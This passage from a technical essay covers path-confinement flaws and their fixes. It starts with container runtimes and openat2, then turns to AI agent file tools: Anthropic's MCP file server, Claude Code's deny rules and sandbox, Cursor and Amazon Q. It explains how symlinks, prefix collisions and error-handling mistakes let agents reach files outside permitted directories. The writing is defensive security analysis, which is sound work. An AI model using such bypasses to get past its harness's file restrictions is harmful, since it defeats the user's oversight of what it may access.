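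The runtime usually has superuser privileges, while the code in the container may be hostile and can rearrange the container's files at any moment. The runtime still has to use path names among those files, for instance to copy a file out or attach a disk. A harness is in a similar position because it uses Ann's privileges in a project where a stranger's install scripts may be running. The two differ mainly in what an attacker could damage, which is the whole machine for a runtime and everything Ann can access for a harness.

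### Paths that changed after the check

The command `docker cp` copies files into and out of Docker containers. Sarai (2019), in *CVE-2018-15664*, traced a flaw in the command to a function that resolved a path as if from inside the container. The function returned a path free of symbolic links, but it returned it as text, which Docker opened later. Code in a running container could add a symbolic link to the path before Docker opened it, and the command could then read or write any file on the host.

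Tõnis Tiigi, a developer at Docker, had raised the possibility earlier, but at the time he and Aleksa Sarai, an engineer at the Linux company SUSE, thought the interval was too short to exploit. Sarai's crude test succeeded in less than 1 percent of attempts, but it needed only ten seconds of repeated attempts to succeed.

As an extra safeguard when copying files into a container, Docker unpacked them in a process confined by `chroot`, a call that changes which directory a process treats as the root. But Docker set that root to the parent of the target directory instead of the container's root, and the container controlled that parent. According to Sarai, this made the attack more likely to succeed. He had already helped fix other flaws in `docker cp` in 2014.

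Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, had a similar problem with subpaths. A subpath is a subdirectory of a storage volume that a user makes available in a container. Kubernetes (2018) reports that containers using subpaths could reach any file on the host, including other containers' volumes (CVE-2017-1002101). The software assumed that a subdirectory of a volume must be inside the volume, but it could be a link to a location outside it.

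The Kubernetes developers first considered resolving the links, checking the result and mounting it (attaching it to the file tree) in a place that users could not change. According to TechBeacon, this plan left one gap between resolving and checking and another between checking and mounting. The final fix resolved the links, then opened the volume and each component below it in turn, refusing any link it found. Kubernetes then mounted the last directory through its open descriptor, according to LWN, a Linux news site. On Windows, it locked each component until the mount was complete.

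This was a sound design, but the feature failed again in 2021 because of a race during the creation of the subpath mount (CVE-2021-25741; Google, 2021). Sysdig explains that Kubernetes ran the standard `mount` program, which resolves symbolic links in the path it receives, instead of making the mount system call itself. Kubernetes had opened the right directory safely, but `mount` then looked it up by name again.

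### runc in 2021 and 2025

Docker and Kubernetes commonly start containers with a smaller program named runc. In 2021, runc had a race condition (CVE-2021-30465) because it found a safe destination for a mount but then passed the path name to the kernel, which resolved it again.

In November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) announced three more flaws. They involve `/proc`, a directory where Linux presents information and settings as files. Some of those settings control the whole machine, so a container must not be able to write to them.

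| Flaw | What runc did | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-31133 | hid sensitive files by mounting the container's `/dev/null`, an empty device, over them | `/dev/null` was really that device |
| CVE-2025-52565 | mounted a terminal device at `/dev/console` | the terminal's path name did not lead to another file |
| CVE-2025-52881 | wrote a process's security label to a file in `/proc` | any real `/proc` file at that path was the right one |

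The first two are link-following flaws. If the container replaced the device with a link, runc mounted the link's target instead and left it writable. While fixing the first one, the developers found that runc also ignored a missing `/dev/null`, which left the sensitive files visible.

Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) attributes the third flaw to an incomplete fix for an earlier one. In 2019 an attacker could make runc write a container's security label to a dummy file, so the restrictions never took effect. The developers then made runc check that the destination was a genuine `/proc` file. But the check still accepted the wrong `/proc` file, and writing the label there could do nothing or crash the host. Sarai reports that the developers knew this kind of attack was possible and had discussed it at conferences, but someone disclosed the flaw before they finished a broader fix.

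The 2025 release contained more than 20 patches and followed an audit of every write operation in runc. Two other runtimes, youki and crun, appeared to have similar flaws, and Sarai described the mistakes as "very easy-to-make". The attacks worked only if the victim started a container with a custom mount configuration, so people who ran only trusted images were not exposed.

In `docker cp`, subpaths and runc, experienced developers repaired one path flaw and later found another in the same program. The checks were often correct, but the program used the path name again afterwards. These cases don't prove that every check on a path name will fail, because advisories only report checks that failed.

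### From openat to openat2

The system call `openat` takes a directory descriptor and a path name, and starts the walk at that directory. If a harness opens Ann's project once and keeps the descriptor, each later walk starts from the same inode, even if somebody renames the project. But `openat` doesn't keep the walk inside the directory. It follows `..` and symbolic links out of it, and if the path name is absolute, it ignores the descriptor.

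A program can close these gaps by opening a path one component at a time, as the subpath fix did. This takes many system calls and requires the programmer to reimplement the kernel's rules for links. Alternatively, the kernel can enforce the boundary while it resolves the path.

Capsicum, a security framework that researchers at Cambridge and Google built for FreeBSD in 2010, turned Unix file descriptors into the kind of capabilities Hardy had wanted. Once a process enters Capsicum's capability mode, none of its code can open files by absolute path name. The process can open only files below directories for which it already holds descriptors.

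In 2014 David Drysdale of Google proposed a Linux flag, `O_BENEATH`, which grew out of the Capsicum work and would have let ordinary programs restrict a single call. Al Viro later proposed a variant, and Sarai revived the idea in 2018. Sarai's slides, *Securing Path Resolution*, describe a series of partial solutions. A program can use an existing flag to refuse a link at the end of a path, and it can check the path for links in the middle, but neither step helps if a directory becomes a link while the path is being resolved.

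Sarai concluded that Linux needed a new system call instead of a new flag. Corbet (2019), in *Restricting path name lookup with openat2()*, explains that `openat` ignores flags it doesn't recognize, so a program that requested restricted path lookup on an older kernel would get an unrestricted open with no warning. `openat2`, added in Linux 5.6 in 2020, returns an error for any unknown flag.

Its caller can combine several restrictions. The table follows Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*.

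| Flag | Effect on the walk | Error if refused |
|---|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | refuses absolute path names, absolute symbolic links, and any `..` or relative link that leaves the starting directory | `EXDEV` |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | treats the starting directory as `/`, so absolute paths and links begin there and `..` stops there | `EXDEV`, if it detects an escape |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | refuses symbolic links in every component, including magic links | `ELOOP` |
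| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | refuses magic links only | `ELOOP` |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | refuses to cross a mount point in either direction | `EXDEV` |
| `RESOLVE_CACHED` | refuses a lookup that needs more than the kernel's cache | `EAGAIN` |

Magic links are entries in `/proc` that look like symbolic links. According to the Linux kernel documentation, each refers to the file itself rather than just its name, so following one can take path resolution outside a container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` and `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` currently block magic links, but the manual advises programmers to set `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` as well because this may change. `RESOLVE_CACHED`, added in Linux 5.12, is for speed, not security.

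`RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` suits container runtimes because it resolves an absolute link as it would resolve inside the container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` is usually better for a harness because it reports when a path leaves the project. Under `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, Ann's link `shared` would lead to `/home/ann/project/srv/team/docs`, which doesn't exist, and the model would get a puzzling message about a missing file.

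### One request through openat2

Suppose the model asks to edit `/home/ann/project/shared/../notes.txt`, which seems to be in the project but leads to `/srv/team/notes.txt`. A harness built on `openat2` could handle the request this way:

1. When the session starts, the harness opens `/home/ann/project` and keeps the descriptor, `project_fd`.
2. The model sends the path name. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` doesn't accept absolute paths, so the harness removes the leading `/home/ann/project/` and keeps `shared/../notes.txt`.
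3. The harness makes a single call:

```c
struct open_how how = {
    .flags   = O_RDWR,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS
};
fd = syscall(SYS_openat2, project_fd,
             "shared/../notes.txt", &how, sizeof(how));
```

4. The kernel starts at the project directory, looks up `shared` and finds a link to an absolute path. It stops there and returns `EXDEV`.
5. The harness tells the model that the path leaves the project. No program has opened anything outside it.

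If `shared` were an ordinary directory, the kernel would enter it, go back to the project through `..`, find `notes.txt` and return a descriptor. The harness would then read and write through that descriptor and never use the path name again.

Suppose that an install script replaces the directory `shared` with a link while the call is running. If the kernel has already passed that component, it returns a descriptor for the file in the project. If it hasn't, it finds the link and the call fails. The script can affect which of these happens, but neither opens a file outside the project. The call has no separate check for the script to race, so Dean and Hu's impossibility theorem doesn't apply.

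The harness still edits text in step 2, but a mistake there matters less than it did for `tarfile` or Cursor. If the harness removes the wrong prefix, the kernel may open the wrong file in the project or report that the file doesn't exist, but it won't open a file outside the project, because the boundary doesn't depend on that text.

`openat2` can open files and directories but can't delete or rename them. To delete `data/old.log`, a harness can use it to open the directory `data` and then call `unlinkat`, which removes a named entry from an open directory. Another program could still swap `old.log` for a different file just before the deletion, but `unlinkat` would only remove an entry in `data`. Renaming works similarly, with one descriptor for the source directory and one for the destination.

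The restriction has no effect on hard links either, since opening one involves no step out of the tree. It also doesn't protect sensitive files inside the tree, such as Cursor's configuration, which need their own rules.

### Dot-dot while directories are moving

A `..` component is the hardest part of a restricted walk. The *namei* patch that allowed these components (Sarai, 2019) starts from the observation that moving down into a subdirectory can't take a walk outside the tree, except through a mount or a magic link. Moving up can, because `..` leads to whatever directory is the parent at that moment.

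Suppose the kernel has walked down to `docs/old` in Ann's project and the rest of the path is `../../notes.txt`. The two upward steps should end at the project directory. If another process moves `old` to the top of the project just before the first step, that step reaches the project directory and the second reaches `/home/ann`. The walk has passed its boundary without stopping there, so a check for whether it is at the boundary would miss the escape. `chroot` has the same weakness.

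An earlier version of the patch set refused every `..` in a restricted walk. The later version allows `..` but checks for renames and mount changes during the walk. The kernel keeps a counter for each, reads both when the walk begins, and compares them again after each `..`. If either has changed, the kernel can't confirm where the walk is, so it returns the error `EAGAIN` and the program can try again.

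The counters cover the whole machine, so an unrelated rename elsewhere on Ann's disk can cause the error. Sarai considered preventing these spurious errors by checking whether the current directory was still below the starting one, but he accepted them because the time spent checking could grow with the length of the path multiplied by the number of renames.

Sarai attacked the new code for several days on several machines without an escape, but acknowledged this was not concrete proof. Dean and Hu's defense had also passed their own tests. The argument for `openat2` is stronger because it doesn't depend on how often an attacker wins the race. A directory's parent can change only through a rename or a moved mount, and the kernel detects both.

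During the review, Viro asked what the restriction guarantees if somebody moves a directory just as the kernel finishes checking it. The guarantee covers the route by which the kernel found the file, not where the file goes afterward. If Ann drags `docs` out of her project while the agent has `docs/plan.txt` open, the agent will keep writing to the file in its new location. The guarantee is still enough to prevent a path name from reaching a file that was never in the project.

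### Libraries for programmers

The code above makes a raw system call because, in early 2026, the manual page still listed no GNU C library function for `openat2`. Few application programmers would write such a call, and a program that must also run on older kernels needs a fallback.

Sarai wrote libpathrs to hide these details. In a comment under Corbet's article, he described it as an easier way to use `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT`, with an emulation for kernels that lack `openat2`. He hoped that such a library could eliminate a whole class of path attacks. His Go library *filepath-securejoin* has an `OpenInRoot` function that uses `openat2` on Linux 5.6 or later. The 2025 runc fixes required extensive work on this Go library.

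Go, a programming language from Google, brought the idea into its standard library in February 2025. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, introduced `os.Root`, an object that represents one directory:

```go
root, err := os.OpenRoot("/home/ann/project")
f, err := root.Open("docs/plan.txt")
```

Every `os.Root` method takes a path relative to the root and returns an error if `..` or a symbolic link leads out of it. The methods follow symbolic links that stay inside the root, provided the links are relative. Neil advises programmers to consider `os.Root` wherever code joins a fixed directory to a file name from elsewhere, as a harness's file tool does. He advises against it for a command-line program whose user may legitimately name any file on the machine.

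The first version could open, create, inspect and remove files. Go's developers later added renaming, linking, recursive deletion and permission changes, so a harness could build most of its file tools on one object.

Neil explains that `os.Root` defends against things an ordinary user can create, such as symbolic links, but not against those that require the superuser, such as bind mounts, which make a directory appear at a second place in the tree. According to the source code (Go, 2024), its methods also don't block special files in `/proc` or device files, and the method for creating a symbolic link doesn't check the link's target. An agent could therefore leave a link to `/srv/team` in the project, as a tar archive can, and a program that doesn't use `os.Root` would later follow it.

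### Flaws in os.Root

Four published flaws allowed some access outside the root:

- **CVE-2025-22873.** A name ending in `../` could open the root's parent directory. According to OSV's *GO-2026-4403* (2026), this didn't extend to the files in the parent or to directories further up.
- **CVE-2026-27139.** Listing a directory could return details of a file outside, such as its size. OSV's *GO-2026-4602* (2026) limits the effect to this metadata. Mui (2026), in *os*, explains that Go listed the directory through its descriptor but then looked up each file's details by name, by which time the directory could have become a link.
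- **CVE-2026-32282.** The method for changing permissions could affect a file outside. OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026) describes how it checked for a link first and then relied on a "do not follow links" flag that the Linux system call silently ignored.
- **CVE-2026-39822.** A path ending in a link and a slash, such as `shared/`, could open the link's target even if it was outside. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) lists fixes in versions 1.25.12 and 1.26.5.

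The second and third flaws repeat the old mistake of checking something and then using a name that may no longer refer to it, in a library meant to prevent that mistake. The permissions flaw also shows how hard it is to document such a race correctly. Go's documentation had warned that a swap could make the method change a link instead of its target, but on Linux the method could change the target.

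The last flaw required no race. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39822* attributes it to the flag `O_NOFOLLOW`, which doesn't stop `openat` from following a link if the path ends in a slash. The first version of `os.Root` had to reproduce the kernel's rules, including this one, because it walked the path itself with calls from the `openat` family. Neil planned to use `openat2` later, mainly for speed, but this would also help with security here because the kernel would apply the boundary to the trailing slash as part of the same walk.

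Despite these flaws, `os.Root` is a much better foundation than a path check in each program, because Go's developers could fix each flaw once for everyone who rebuilt their software with the new version. But the trailing-slash flaw allowed a full escape, even though specialists wrote the code for this one purpose. A team that writes its own component-by-component walk should therefore expect to make similar mistakes.

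### macOS, Windows, Node and Python

`openat2` exists only on Linux, but FreeBSD has an equivalent of its `RESOLVE_BENEATH` flag. According to the Linux manual, Linux modeled `RESOLVE_BENEATH` on FreeBSD's `O_BENEATH` but avoided a bug that made the original effectively insecure. FreeBSD 13 then replaced `O_BENEATH` with `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH`, based on the Linux version.

The Go proposal for `os.Root` notes that modern Unix systems have `openat` and that Windows can open a file relative to a directory handle with `NtCreateFile`. On macOS, the `O_NOFOLLOW_ANY` flag refuses symbolic links anywhere in a path. A harness can therefore build a directory-relative open on any of these systems, but outside Linux and FreeBSD it may have to implement more of it itself.

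`os.Root` gives Go programs one interface across operating systems, though its behavior varies between them. On Windows, an open root prevents anyone from renaming or deleting the directory. On Unix, the root still refers to the directory after it is renamed. Given the path `a/../b`, Unix looks up `a` and follows it if it is a symbolic link, while Windows removes `a/..` before the lookup, so it opens `b` even if `a` doesn't exist.

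Many agent tools run on Node.js, which executes JavaScript outside the browser. Node's file functions do not include `openat`. Neil explains that, as a result, Go code compiled to run on Node has the same `os.Root` methods, but the root is only a directory name, and a link swapped in after the check can lead outside it. A Node harness can check paths with `realpath`, but it needs a native add-on or a small helper program to get the kernel's guarantee.

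Python's support is somewhat better, because `os.open` accepts a directory descriptor through its `dir_fd` argument where the system allows it. This provides the behavior of plain `openat`, so the programmer still has to open the path components one by one and refuse links, or call `openat2` through a library.

There is no clear public evidence that any major agent product had built its file tools on `openat2`, `os.Root` or an equivalent by late 2026. Node's lack of such functions may be part of the reason. Some products instead rely on operating system sandboxes such as Landlock and Bubblewrap, which also restrict shell commands, whereas a directory-relative open protects only the code that calls it.

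### What the restriction costs

Programs that adopt these calls can fail in ways that path checks don't. The 2025 version of runc at first retried each `openat2` call up to 32 times after an `EAGAIN` error. On busy machines this wasn't always enough, and some containers failed to start, with the error "possible attack detected". Sarai estimated a worst-case failure rate of about 3 percent from a test that renamed files constantly on all 16 cores of his laptop. The released version added more retries and a time limit, and Sarai then saw no failures in more than 50,000 tests.

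Builds and branch changes can also rename many files in an agent's project. A harness should retry the call a limited number of times and then report a temporary failure. If it reports an attack or a permission problem instead, the model may give up on a legitimate task or try the shell, where the restriction doesn't apply. Removing `..` before the call would avoid most of these errors, but on Unix it can change which file the path leads to. The kernel would still keep the result inside the project.

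Strict rules also break setups that people depend on. The runc patches initially rejected mount destinations that included a link to a missing file. Sarai considered such links rare and hard to handle safely, but restored support after more than one software distributor complained. The Linux manual warns against setting `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` or `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` indiscriminately, because an operating system update may turn a directory into a link or a mount point. A reader of Corbet's article worried that programmers would use the mount restriction without thinking and then tell users to rearrange their disks.

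Speed is a smaller concern. Neil warns that `os.Root` can be much slower than an ordinary open for paths with many components. Ann is unlikely to notice, because a model takes seconds to write a tool call, but she might during a search through a large project.

For agents, the biggest drawback is probably losing legitimate links that lead outside the project. Ann made `shared` to keep her team's documents at hand. A Python virtual environment, a private set of packages for one project, often contains a link to the system's Python program. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` blocks both links, and also blocks absolute links that point back into the project. The kernel can't distinguish a link that Ann made from one that arrived in an archive.

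Falling back to an ordinary open whenever the restricted one fails would remove the protection. A harness could instead let Ann approve a second directory. It would open `/srv/team/docs`, show her the opened directory's location, and keep the descriptor if she agreed. The model would then request files relative to that directory, with the same restrictions as in the project. Because the harness opens the directory before asking Ann, nobody can replace it between her approval and the first use.

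## Path checks in the MCP file server and in Claude Code

Node.js has no built-in directory-relative open, so agent tools written for it usually check a path name and then use it. Anthropic's reference file server for agents works this way. In 2025 a researcher found two mistakes in its check, one in how it compared path names and one in how it handled errors. Claude Code has also had path flaws, and one kind recurred four months after the first fix.

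### The protocol and its file server

Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard behind Cursor's `mcp.json` file, connects language models to files, databases and online services. *EscapeRoute*, Beber's report for the security company Cymulate, compares it to a USB-C port because any application that supports the standard can use any service that does. A separate program, the MCP server, offers the model a set of tools. The application contains an MCP client, which passes the model's tool calls to the server to carry out.

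Anthropic maintains a file server as one of several reference implementations. Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, a copy of the server's documentation, lists tools for reading, writing, moving and searching files and for managing directories. The user names the permitted directories when starting the server:

```
mcp-server-filesystem /home/ann/project
```

Like a harness, the server runs with Ann's privileges, so only its own code keeps the model inside the project.

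The client can also supply the list of directories through a feature called roots. Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2025) describes roots as defining the boundaries within which servers can operate. The Model Context Protocol draft of 2026 calls them informational guidance that the protocol does not enforce. Version 2026-07-28 then deprecated the feature, and the Model Context Protocol documentation tells developers to pass directories through tool parameters, resource addresses or the server's configuration instead. These options are not equally safe as boundaries, because the model fills in a tool's parameters and could choose its own limits if the server took its permitted directory from one of them.

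### A neighboring directory with a similar name

The first flaw, CVE-2025-53110, was in the comparison between the requested path name and the permitted directory. The server put the requested path name into a standard form, which removed any `..`, and then tested whether the text began with the name of a permitted directory. Suppose Ann keeps an earlier copy of her work in `/home/ann/project-old`. Python can show the mistake beside a correct comparison:

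```python
>>> from pathlib import PurePosixPath
>>> allowed = "/home/ann/project"
>>> wanted = "/home/ann/project-old/notes.txt"
>>> wanted.startswith(allowed)
True
>>> PurePosixPath(wanted).is_relative_to(allowed)
False
```

The first test compares characters, and `/home/ann/project` matches the start of the longer name. The second test compares whole components. `home` and `ann` match, but `project` and `project-old` are different names, so the file is outside. A program can get the same result from a text comparison by adding a slash to the end of the permitted name, as long as it handles the directory itself as a special case. MITRE's `/safe_dir/` example, which failed because of `..`, had that final slash and would have handled this case correctly.

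The program still has to resolve the path before it compares components, since `is_relative_to` would accept `/home/ann/project/../notes.txt`.

Of all the flaws in agent file tools, this one could most easily cause harm without an attacker. People often name a backup or second copy by adding a suffix to the original name. An agent looking for an older version of a function might find `project-old`, and the server would let the agent edit it, even though Ann would have reason to think that only `project` was open to changes.

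Claude Code had the same mistake (CVE-2025-54794), which Beber also reported. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* attributes it to matching path prefixes instead of comparing canonical paths. According to GitLab, version 0.2.111 fixed it.

### A refusal that the error handler discarded

The file server did try to deal with symbolic links. After the text comparison, it called `realpath` to find where the path really led, then compared the result with the permitted directories. The second flaw, CVE-2025-53109, was in the code around that check. In simplified form, the logic was:

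```js
try {
  const real = await realpath(wanted);
  if (!inside(real)) throw new Error("outside");
  return real;
} catch (error) {
  // intended for files that do not exist yet
  const parent = await realpath(dirname(wanted));
  if (!inside(parent)) throw error;
  return wanted;
}
```

The `catch` block handles files that the server is about to create. `realpath` fails for these files, so the server checks the parent directory instead. But a JavaScript `catch` block receives every error thrown in its `try` block, including the one the server throws to refuse a path.

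Suppose Ann's project contains a symbolic link `plan.txt` that leads to `/srv/team/plan.txt`. When the model asks to read `/home/ann/project/plan.txt`, the server does the following:

1. It finds that the path name begins with the permitted directory.
2. It resolves the link and gets `/srv/team/plan.txt`.
3. It finds that this path is outside and raises an error.
4. Its `catch` block handles the error as though the file were missing. The parent directory is `/home/ann/project`, which is permitted.
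5. It returns the original path name. The kernel follows the link when the server opens the file.

The check in step 3 produced the right result, but the error handler replaced it with the wrong one. This happened only if the link was the last component of the path. For a path such as `shared/plan.txt`, the parent directory is outside the project, so the second check refused it. In the code that Beber published, another `catch` block caught this refusal and reported that the parent directory did not exist. A model that receives this message may try to create the directory, or search elsewhere for a file that is where it expected.

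A check that accepts a path after an error is hard to catch with ordinary testing. A developer who tries a normal file, a missing file and a path outside the directory sees three correct results. The flaw appears only when the check treats one error as another. Python's extraction filter had a similar fault because `realpath` returned a partly resolved path after an unexpected error. In both cases, the safe rule is to make an exception only for "no such file" and refuse the path after any other error.

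Even that exception needs care, because `realpath` also reports a missing file when a link exists but its target doesn't. A program that then tries to create the file follows the link and creates the target, unless it uses exclusive creation.

None of the file server's documented tools can create symbolic links, so an attacker needs another way to put one in place, such as a downloaded repository, an archive or a second account on the same machine. As with `tarfile`, an attacker who can write any file could also run code, which Beber demonstrated with a file that the system reads at login.

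During one of Beber's tests, Claude noticed that it had used a directory that wasn't on its list of permitted directories, and said this might be a security vulnerability. By then the server had already given it access. Such comments may help a user discover a flaw, but they can't replace a check that runs before the server opens a file.

### The July 2025 release

Beber reported both flaws on March 30, 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the report on May 1 and released the fixes on July 1.

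The release also changed how the server writes files. Miggo's *CVE-2025-53110* explains that the old code checked a path name and then wrote to it, which left time for somebody to replace the file with a link. The new code treats two cases differently:

- For a new file, the server uses exclusive creation.
- For an existing file, it writes the new contents to a temporary file and renames that file over the old one.

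Renaming acts on the directory entry. If an attacker has put a link there since the check, the rename replaces the link and leaves its target unchanged. Renaming also protects a file that has a second name (a hard link) outside the project, because the project's name gets a new inode and the other name keeps the old one. If Ann created the hard link on purpose, she may notice that her two names no longer refer to the same file.

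These changes protect only the last component of a path between check and use, and only during a write. Exclusive creation and renaming both take a path name, so the kernel walks through the parent directories again and follows any link that has appeared there since the check. Neither change protects reads, because a read doesn't create or rename a file.

AgentJury, a website that rates agent tools, lists the remaining race among the server's faults. Its reviews look automated, so this is weak evidence by itself, but the claim is consistent with what Node's file functions can do. Zealynx's *TOCTOU (Filesystem)* recommends `openat2` or operations relative to an open directory. Where those are unavailable, removing the attacker's permission to write in the directory can protect a server. Zealynx considers this rarely practical for an MCP server that runs under a developer's account, and adds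 that the developer's own changes can race with the agent's.

### Different scores and version numbers

Most vulnerability records give a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scores for these two flaws depend on who calculated them and which version of CVSS they used.

| Whose score | Name-comparison flaw (53110) | Link flaw (53109) |
|---|---|---|
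| GitHub, CVSS 4.0 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Beber | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| GitLab's database, CVSS 3.1 | 9.6 | |

GitHub's scores appear in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) and OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025). Beber announced the other pair of scores in a post that Intruder reproduces, and the 9.6 comes from GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025). GitHub gave both flaws the same ratings in every category, even though the link flaw could give access to any file and the other only to directories with similar names. Beber's higher score for the link flaw reflects that difference better.

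The advisories also differ on which version fixes the flaw. The maintainers' advisory, Model Context Protocol's *Path validation bypass via colliding path prefix* (2025), lists 0.6.3 as fixed but recommends 0.6.4. INCIBE and OSV give 0.6.4, while GitLab lists only 2025.7.1. All of them treat 2025.7.1 (sometimes written 2025.7.01) as fixed, so the discrepancy doesn't affect users on that version or later.

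### Claude Code's deny rules

The file server's check grants access to a directory. Claude Code also lets users write deny rules, which name files it must not access. Ann might write one for `/home/ann/project/.env`, because many projects keep passwords and keys in a `.env` file. She can't block the whole directory because the agent needs the rest of the project.

Two advisories describe almost the same failure of these rules. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59829* (2025), from October 3, explains that Claude Code did not account for symbolic links when it checked deny rules. If Ann denied access to `.env`, the agent could still open the file through a link it could reach. Version 1.0.120 fixed this. On February 6, 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026) recorded that versions before 2.1.7 still failed to "strictly enforce" deny rules for files reached through symbolic links.

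The published records don't explain why the first repair was insufficient. The word "strictly" suggests that Claude Code enforced the rules in some situations but not others. That would be plausible in a harness where reading, searching and editing are separate tools, because a developer can add link resolution to one and forget another. Products with more than one interface have the same problem. Cursor's editor and its command-line agent needed separate repairs for their case-sensitivity flaw. *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송태섭, 2026) describes a researcher's November 2026 report that Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor still hid a link's target when asking for approval, after Anthropic had fixed the command-line version.

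Failures of deny rules are also hard to notice. If a harness wrongly allows a denied file, the tool call succeeds and looks like any other, whereas wrongly refusing a file in a permitted directory stops the task and the user complains. Ann would have to read the session's record and recognize the link's name to notice the failure.

### Why denying a name is harder than granting a directory

To enforce a deny rule, a harness has to recognize the file under every name that leads to it. The rule contains one name, and the model can ask for the file by another. The harness can compare the two in several ways, which catch different cases:

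| How the agent reaches `.env` | Compare path names as written | Compare resolved paths | Compare inodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| by the name in the rule | refused | refused | refused |
| through a symbolic link | allowed | refused | refused |
| through a hard link | allowed | allowed | refused |
| through a copy of the file | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Resolving only the requested path can even weaken the rule. Suppose `.env` is a symbolic link to `/home/ann/keys/project.env`. The harness resolves the request to that path, compares it with `/home/ann/project/.env`, and finds no match. It also has to resolve the name in the rule on every request, because Ann may change the link during the session.

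Hard links remain a problem, as shown by a flaw in ONNX, software for storing and exchanging AI models. An April 2026 advisory, which GCVE reproduces, describes checks that caught symbolic links but let a hard link through. Comparing inodes would catch the link, but the harness would need the inode of every denied file. That is easy for one named file but harder for a rule such as "every file ending in `.pem`", because the harness would have to search the disk for matching files before it could tell whether a file with a different extension was one of them.

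Comparing names or inodes can't identify copies of a protected file. If a build script copies `.env` into an output directory, the copy has a new name and a new inode. The harness would need to track where the file's contents go, which ordinary file permissions don't do either. Shell commands also bypass rules that only the file tools apply.

Granting access to a directory is easier because the harness only has to ensure that a path stays inside the directory as the kernel resolves it, whatever other names the file has. `openat2` can check this during resolution. If a path contains an unfamiliar spelling or an unexpected link, the call fails unless the kernel can follow the path without leaving the directory. Hard links remain a gap, but somebody must first create one in the permitted directory.

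This advantage comes from the kernel's check, so a program doesn't gain it just by having a list of permitted directories. The MCP file server had such a list, and both of its flaws let the model reach files outside those directories. When a rule permits a directory, the harness can have the kernel check whether a path stays inside it. Ordinary Linux has no matching flag for a deny rule, which would need to make `open` refuse a particular inode under all its names.

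Users will still want exceptions within a permitted directory. It is most reliable to keep secrets out of that directory and give the agent a sample file with dummy values. If a program needs the real `.env` in the project, Ann can run the agent under another account that has no permission to read it. The kernel then applies the file's own permissions, whichever name the agent uses to open it.

### Similar advisories in 2026

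Other agent products had link-following and path traversal flaws during the year:

- **January 7, two independent MCP file servers.** INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67366* (2026) describes how `filesystem-mcp` checked a path before resolving its links. In `fast-filesystem-mcp`, according to OSV's *GHSA-j893-m93w-jwjw* (2026), the check used a function that tidies the text of a path and never resolves links.
- **June 23, Amazon Q Developer.** AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) reports that the coding assistant did not validate symbolic links, so a crafted project could lead it to a file outside the workspace. Version 1.69.0 of its language server fixed this. OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) gives a score of 8.5.
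- **June 25, Cursor.** NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail* describes a check that resolved the path before a write but went back to the original path if resolution failed. Cursor then wrote through the link without asking the user. Version 3.0 fixed the flaw, which GitHub scored at 9.3.
- **August 5, AWS Transform MCP Server.** AWS's *CVE-2026-18953* (2026) reports that a tool for downloading results could write outside its working directory. Version 0.1.5 fixed it.

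Cursor's flaw closely resembles the link flaw that Anthropic had fixed a year earlier. Both programs resolved the path correctly in the normal case but used the unresolved path after an error. The two independent servers made the simpler mistake of ignoring links in their checks.

Claude Code had another flaw in April, CVE-2026-39861. Its sandbox prevented commands from writing outside the workspace but let them create symbolic links that pointed there. Claude Code itself ran outside the sandbox, and when it later wrote to such a link, it followed the link without asking for confirmation. As GitLab explains, neither the sandboxed commands nor Claude Code itself could write outside the workspace alone, but together they could. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, since a process with little authority prepared a name and one with more authority used it. NVD lists 2.1.64 as the fixed version.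 OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) gives the flaw two scores, 7.7 under CVSS 4.0 and 10.0 under 3.1.

Claude Code also had the old problem with temporary files. Its `/copy` command wrote the model's response to a fixed path, and GitLab explains that another user on the machine could place a link there in advance (CVE-2026-46406). Creating the file with `mkstemp` would have prevented this.

The PyPI page for *fsguard-mcp*, a competing file server, reports five path confinement flaws in two official MCP servers within ten months. Its author has a product to promote, so the count needs some caution. *fsguard-mcp* resolves links before it compares paths, which would have stopped both 2025 flaws, but it still has the race if it then opens the file by name. Lv and colleagues tested five open-source agents, Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. They triggered 44 flaws in the running programs,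 including path traversal and flaws unrelated to files, such as code injection. Twelve of the 44 had received CVE numbers by publication.

Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* blames the standard file functions of most programming languages, which were designed for convenience rather than hostile conditions. That explains much of this list, because the most obvious function for reading a file follows links, and the programmer has to add every protection separately.

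### How much harm was likely

These flaws are less alarming than their highest scores suggest. GitHub rated the second deny-rule flaw 2.3 because an attack depended on existing conditions and had a limited effect. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) lists 7.5 for the same flaw under the older scoring system, while GitLab scored the first deny-rule flaw 6.5. GitLab's two assessments differ only in whether an attack requires some action by the user, so the higher score isn't good evidence that the second flaw was worse.

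The fixes also reached many users quickly. Claude Code updates itself by default, and both deny-rule fixes arrived that way. Beber observed high adoption of the fixed file server soon after its release, though he gave no figure. By comparison, Python users waited eighteen years for a safe default in `tarfile`.

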